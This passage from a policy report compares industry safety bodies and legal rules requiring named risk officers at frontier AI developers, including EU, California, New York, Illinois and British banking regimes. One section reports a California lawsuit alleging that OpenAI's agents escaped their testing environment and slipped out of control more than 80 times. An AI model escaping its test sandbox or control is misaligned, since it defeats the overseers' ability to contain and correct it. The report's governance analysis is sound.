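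A bank that only reads other banks' warnings faces no such penalty. It may have less influence, because seats on the committees that set the official threat level depend partly on how much a person shares. This reward for sharing is mild, but it costs nothing and an AI forum could easily copy it.

The centre's size suggests that banks find its warnings useful, but it is not a measure of how many attacks the warnings have stopped. The centre's design also suits the problem unusually well, because a bank loses little by describing a criminal's malicious software. An AI developer that reports a dangerous ability in its own model reveals something about its next product.

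### The forum for insurers' risk officers

The CRO Forum is the closest existing model for risk officers who work through a shared body. Its members are the chief risk officers of large multinational insurers, mostly based in Europe, according to the company directory Motherbase. The forum promotes good risk management, works to align regulation with it, and studies emerging risks, according to a 2015 article for the Geneva Association, an insurance research group. Volunteers from member companies form working parties, which publish a paper at the end of most projects.

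The CRO Forum regularly publishes a "risk radar", which rates threats to insurers over the next five years and beyond as low, medium or high. It has added biodiversity, mental health and inequality to the radar (Insurance Insider, *CRO Forum adds biodiversity, mental health and inequality to risk radar*). The Forum also published a paper on what insurers should learn from the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

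A similar group, the North American CRO Council, had members from 23 leading insurers when it announced its formation in 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). It later grew to 30 insurers with about three quarters of the US industry's assets. Celentano explains in *North American CRO Council* that the group wanted "a unified voice" to make sure new risk standards suited North American insurers. Its members therefore compare methods and try to influence the rules that apply to them.

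These accounts describe meetings, papers and contacts with regulators. None measures whether participating insurers have smaller losses or fail less often, so the two groups show that risk officers can cooperate for years, but not that cooperation makes their companies safer.

The main benefit of a shared forum for an AI risk officer might be evidence to use in arguments inside their own company. An officer who wants more staff to check test results could tell the chief executive that four competitors already have such staff. The officers could also agree on a common format for reporting a disputed release to a board. But only a few frontier developers have anyone who could attend. A group that also lobbied would find it harder to criticise its members, which is why INPO stays out of campaigns to promote nuclear power.

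### Conditions that separate the cases

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King draws similar lessons from research on several industries. In his view, effective programmes have outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a place to discuss and change the rules. The four bodies differ mainly in the first two.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | FS-ISAC | CRO Forum |
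|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Every US nuclear utility belongs | Required for members of the trade association; many companies stay outside | Open to regulated financial firms and their associations | Chief risk officers of large insurers |
| Inspection | Visits about every two years, with a rating | Self-assessment at first; outside audits of management systems from 2005 | None in its rules | None described |
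| Penalties | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, suspension | Expulsion possible, but never used by 2000 | Loss of membership for misconduct; none for failing to share | None described |
| Shared liability | Strong, through law and reputation | Mainly reputation | Common attackers and connected systems | Limited |
| Government backing | The NRC can shut a plant | Pollution laws apply, but no regulator enforces the codes | Agencies exchange warnings but don't force members to share | Regulators supervise the insurers, not the forum |

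Inspection and penalties seem to matter most where safety costs a company money and benefits other people. Where a warning helps the recipient directly, as at FS-ISAC, members can gain a good deal without inspection or penalties. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and INPO had so many advantages that nobody can tell which made it effective.

### Applying the comparison to AI developers

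AI developers share some of the nuclear utilities' fear that one company's accident would hurt them all. If one company's model helped to cause mass deaths, governments would probably restrict every developer. But no law makes OpenAI pay for an accident at Anthropic, and smaller failures can help a rival, because customers can switch to another model within hours. Developers therefore share a much stronger interest in preventing catastrophes than in preventing the everyday shortcuts that make them more likely.

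American utilities founded INPO when they faced less competition and kept it after some electricity markets opened up, which suggests that competition need not destroy an established body. Starting one when companies are already competing intensely is harder, because a developer that gives inspectors an extra month could lose its lead. A utility doesn't lose customers to a rival by preparing for an INPO visit.

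Having few members should make it easier to notice who is cheating, but harder to staff inspections with experts borrowed from other members. The nuclear industry expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. With half a dozen frontier developers, almost every borrowed expert would come from a direct rival of the company being inspected and might see its unreleased work. An AI inspectorate would therefore need more permanent staff and more outsiders, which would cost more. INPO's budget is more than 35 times the Frontier Model Forum's latest reported annual revenue.

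New companies could also decline to join, and in 2026 INPO was struggling to recruit start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one start-up thought it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Some of the others may join when they need insurance.

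At the same time, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of existing plants, and Nieh defended this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. A private body can weaken itself this way, because its success becomes a reason to relax the public oversight that helped it succeed. Governments could make the same mistake with the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, especially if they treat it as a replacement for public oversight before it has inspected anyone.

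Rivalry between countries hinders the sharing of safety information but does not always prevent it. INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the world's nuclear companies formed after the Chernobyl accident. The centre's members include two Chinese companies, so American and Chinese operators belong to the same system of peer review. But INPO admits that US export controls have reduced what it shares with the world association. AI developers would face tighter limits, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help a rival reproduce it. They could more safely begin by sharing warnings about accidents and failed safeguards.

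The choice of cases makes safety bodies look better than they probably are. INPO has lasted more than 45 years and can point to obvious improvement, while bodies that collapsed after two years left little to study. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that these codes arise only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters that gave reluctant companies a strong reason to cooperate. AI developers are trying to build their institutions before a disaster on that scale, which is wiser but gives each company less reason to accept unpleasant inspections.

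King and Lenox could test whether Responsible Care worked only because the law had required chemical plants, members or not, to report their emissions since before the programme began. Frontier developers publish no comparable series on failed safeguards or near misses. To find out later whether a shared body made its members safer, companies inside and outside it need to start recording the same figures before it opens.

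## Legal duties to name a responsible officer

Legislators could order AI developers to appoint a risk officer, as American regulators did with large banks. The European Union and three American states now have rules for frontier developers, but none requires the post outright. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it gives a chief risk officer as an example of how a company can meet one of the code's commitments. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe their internal governance but let them choose the people involved.

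### How the EU code divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which it calls systemic risk. The code of practice is a voluntary way for a company to show that it is meeting those duties. In the code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, split the management of risk into four responsibilities and describe an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

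- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes carrying out risk assessments, belongs to at least one other senior executive, for example "a Chief Risk Officer or a Vice President, Safety & Security Framework".
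- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board whether everyone else's work is adequate.

This is the three lines model with a board committee on top. The executive in charge of monitoring "must not also be responsible for" research, product development or any other core business that could produce the risk.

That condition is awkward for Anthropic, which has signed the code and whose Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, is also its chief science officer. The company isn't in breach, because a signatory may divide the work in another way that suits its structure. Anthropic could also give the monitoring job to a different executive. But if it relied on Kaplan alone, it would lose the presumption and have to persuade the EU's AI Office that its arrangement was adequate.

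The code also commits boards to overseeing these people's resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team that needs computing time to rerun a test could cite this commitment, although the code requires only "appropriate" amounts. The code is weaker on job security. Samwald and colleagues list independence for risk staff, suitable incentives and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities, but only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The model arrangement has no rule on who may dismiss the chief risk officer, so a company could copy it exactly and still let the chief executive fire the officer for opposing a launch.

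Under the code, a signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Under the model arrangement, the executive who owns the risk would direct the response to such an emergency. In the earlier example of criminals using the flaw-finding model against hospitals, that would be the head of product, who had wanted to launch on time. He knows the product best but also has the most to lose from withdrawing it.

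By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that deals with risk officers, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the AI Act, but it can show that it does so by other means.

The European Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. The code is voluntary, so any fine would be for breaking the act. Four months is too short for much of an enforcement record,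 and it is unclear whether the Commission would treat a risk officer's conflict of interest as a breach.

### California: governance practices and protected employees

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, one of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the rest. A company could satisfy that requirement by appointing a risk officer or a committee, or perhaps just by describing its management meetings in the framework.

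A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A promise that a named officer will approve every release therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. This gives companies a reason to leave such promises out, because a vague framework is harder to violate. They can also change the framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

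Even for the smallest company covered, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is less than two years of the salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and a public lawsuit would hurt a company in other ways, but the attorney general first has to find out that something went wrong. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

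The most useful part of the law for a risk officer may be its protection of staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should normally include a chief risk officer. A developer may not punish them for telling a superior, the attorney general or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property losses.

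In the invented release decision, the risk officer might struggle to prove that weak safeguards on the flaw-finding model created a danger on that scale. But the law also protects reports that the company has broken the law's own provisions, including the duty to follow its published framework. An officer who told the risk committee that the launch would break the framework would have a good claim to protection if the chief executive then fired her. Once she showed that her report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court could also grant temporary relief while the case continued.

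These provisions supply some of the job security that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own arrangements lack. But they cover reports only to a limited set of people, which excludes private evaluators such as METR, so they would be less help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers.

The law also provides a way for warnings to reach directors without going through the chief executive. Large developers must let these employees report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They needn't share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. A quarterly summary would usually arrive too late to stop an imminent launch, but it could show directors that the same complaint keeps recurring.

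### New York: a requirement that disappeared

New York briefly came closer to requiring a responsible officer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The original required developers to designate senior compliance personnel in their safety protocols and pay for an annual independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, dropped both requirements and copied much of California's wording.

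The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They removed a section that protected employees, expressly including corporate officers, from retaliation. Chief risk officers in New York therefore lost a specific protection as well as a possible legal basis for their post.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires each large developer to give the state the names of a main contact and two alternates. The main contact's job is "receiving inquiries" from government bodies, which a junior lawyer with no say over releases could do.

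The state's Department of Financial Services could still ask for more, because a new office there will administer the act and can make rules, including on additional reporting. The department's cybersecurity rules already require financial firms to have a chief information security officer, who must sign an annual statement about compliance along with the chief executive. The office might try to write a similar rule for AI developers. The developers would probably reply that lawmakers considered requiring them to designate senior people and deliberately removed that requirement.

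### Illinois: an auditor who examines the officer's power

Illinois took a more promising route when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits and the duty to publish a framework both start on January 1, 2028.

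The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. The law does not separately require a company to appoint such people, but an auditor who found none would have to discuss their absence. Empowerment matters even more than designation, because the bank studies suggested that a title alone does little. An auditor in Illinois could ask whether the officer has ever delayed a release, how many staff she has and who can dismiss her.

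To prevent conflicts of interest, the audit rules also bar the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and an appropriately redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets or security, among other reasons, but it would be hard to justify treating a finding that the company ignores its risk officer as a trade secret.

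The penalties are for failures such as skipping the audit, hiding an incident or breaking the company's own framework, and they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A bad finding about the officer would not lead directly to a fine, so any pressure to strengthen a weak officer would have to come from directors, investors and the press.

| Rules | Named senior person | Internal governance | Status | Maximum penalty |
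|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | A chief risk officer is one example in the model arrangement | Detailed division of four responsibilities | Voluntary; enforcement powers under the AI Act due from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Not required | The framework must describe it | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
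| New York RAISE Act | Contacts for inquiries only | The framework must describe it in detail | Takes effect January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not directly required, but auditors assess senior staff's designation and power | The framework must describe it | Framework and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Federal proposals

Congress could replace all three state laws. Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI rules. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress acted before 2028, the Illinois audits might never start.

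Anthropic's recommended federal rules are stricter than the state laws on one point, because they would require a company to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Regulators, journalists and the company's own staff would then know whom to ask. But the company would choose the person, who could be the chief executive, a lawyer or an executive with no power to delay a release. A federal law could combine Anthropic's proposed requirement with the Illinois test of whether the officer has any real authority, and neither provision would require a new agency.

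### The first large case

California's investigation of OpenAI is an early sign of how a state might use its powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was following the state's laws.

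The lawsuit followed in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the OpenAI company and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but does not name any executive. Its title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the testing environment. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, it matters whose job it was to notice the signs and stop the tests. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information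 and redacted messages. If the law had required OpenAI to name an officer responsible for internal testing, investigators would have known whose records to ask for first, though that requirement alone would not have prevented the attack.

### How Britain makes senior bankers answerable

In a British bank, regulators would already have a document showing whose job it was. After the 2007–2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016. It works like this:

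1. The bank identifies everyone in a senior role that the rules cover, including the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the head of operations and technology. Regulators must approve most of them before they start.
2. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together, which should expose any gaps.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up who was responsible for that part of the business.
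4. Regulators can act against that manager if they show that he or she failed to take steps that a person in the same position could reasonably have taken.
5. They can fine the manager or ban him or her from senior jobs in finance. The bank may not pay the fine.

Parliament's original law made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but in May 2016 a new act moved the burden of proof to the regulators, so managers are not automatically liable when something goes wrong in their department.

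If a similar regime covered the developer in the invented release decision, and the head of product recorded a score of 20 after discarding two sound tasks, he would have to explain why he ignored the logs. The risk officer would have her own statement of responsibilities and could produce the memo in which she objected. If she had stayed silent because he was her boss, she might be liable too. This would give her a strong reason to object in writing and him a reason to read the objection carefully.

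Official evaluations of the regime have been fairly positive. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reported that around 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to answer their own supervisor favourably, and the survey couldn't show whether banks were failing less often. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how financial firms treat customers, had found that banks were taking the regime seriously, but that many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

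Fines have been rare. In an early case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had to pay about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case most relevant to resilience came in 2023.

### The TSB migration

TSB, a British bank, rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, it planned to move TSB's customers to a new system that Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. TSB made the main move over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but the new system failed as soon as customers started using it. People couldn't log in or make payments, and branches and telephone lines had problems. The bank did not fully recover until December, and it paid £32.7 million in compensation.

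The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600 if he had not agreed to settle.

Abarca's breach was failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier, SABIS, properly. SABIS depended on many other companies, and TSB needed to know whether all of them were ready. The regulator found that Abarca had not obtained enough assurance about this before the move, and had not made sure that TSB kept checking whether SABIS was able to do the job. The regulator had to show only that supervising the supplier was his responsibility and that he had done too little, not that he had caused every fault.

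An AI developer could make the same mistake by basing its emergency plan on a cloud company's assurance that it can shut off stolen copies of a model within an hour. A personally liable resilience officer would have good reason to ask for a drill at night and record how long the shutdown took.

The case also shows some limits of personal liability. The regime had been in force for two years when the migration failed, so the threat of a fine did not make Abarca careful enough. The penalty came five years after the failure. At the pace Gomez and colleagues cited, a developer would release about 16 more models in that time.

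### Would personal liability help AI companies?

The best argument for personal duties is that they influence decisions before anything goes wrong. A risk officer who could face a fine has a reason to refuse a request from the chief executive that she might otherwise accept, and she can explain the refusal without accusing anyone of bad faith. The British surveys are consistent with this, but they mostly record opinions, and no one has measured well how many disasters the regime has prevented.

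A more certain benefit is knowing who is to blame. The regulator could identify Abarca because supervising the supplier was part of his job. In California, investigators have to reconstruct OpenAI's internal responsibilities from whatever the company gives them. Even without fines for individuals, a written map of responsibilities would save investigators time after an accident and help a board find gaps beforehand.

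The named officer can become a scapegoat. The bank's fine was roughly 600 times Abarca's, but the regulators fined no other TSB executive over the migration, even though a review by the law firm Slaughter and May had criticised the board for not questioning the plan and its timetable closely enough. It is fair to punish a manager who neglected his own duties, but a technical executive may be an easier target than the board that approved the project.

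The risk would be greater at an AI developer if the law named only a risk officer, since that person often has no power to decide on a release. Product managers could become bolder because somebody else would take the blame, which would repeat the licensing problem at banks. The British regime reduces this danger by giving the chief executive and the heads of business areas their own duties. The EU code separates ownership from monitoring, which has a similar advantage, but it creates no personal fines. A law for AI developers should likewise make the head of product answerable for the accuracy of any test score they change.

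Box-ticking is also likely. A manager who has to prove she took reasonable steps will collect emails and signed forms, some of which do nothing for safety. The British banks that couldn't describe a breach in their own business had the paperwork but didn't fully understand it. AI developers might do worse, because for many frontier risks nobody has yet settled which steps are reasonable. Regulators could start with steps that are easy to check, such as rerunning disputed tests and practising a shutdown, and leave harder judgments to the board.

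The evidence that liability drives away good candidates is weaker. Financial firms have complained about slow approvals and the cost of the regime, and in July 2025 the British government proposed reforms meant to halve the burden. The regime is expensive to run, but British banks still fill their senior jobs. AI developers would recruit from a much smaller pool, so even a few refusals could hurt them. A fine the size of Abarca's would hardly frighten an executive with millions of dollars in company shares, but a ban from senior jobs in the industry might frighten the best candidates as well as the careless ones. Legislators could reserve bans for people who hide test results or ignore clear warnings, and protect officers who recorded an honest objection before the board overruled them.
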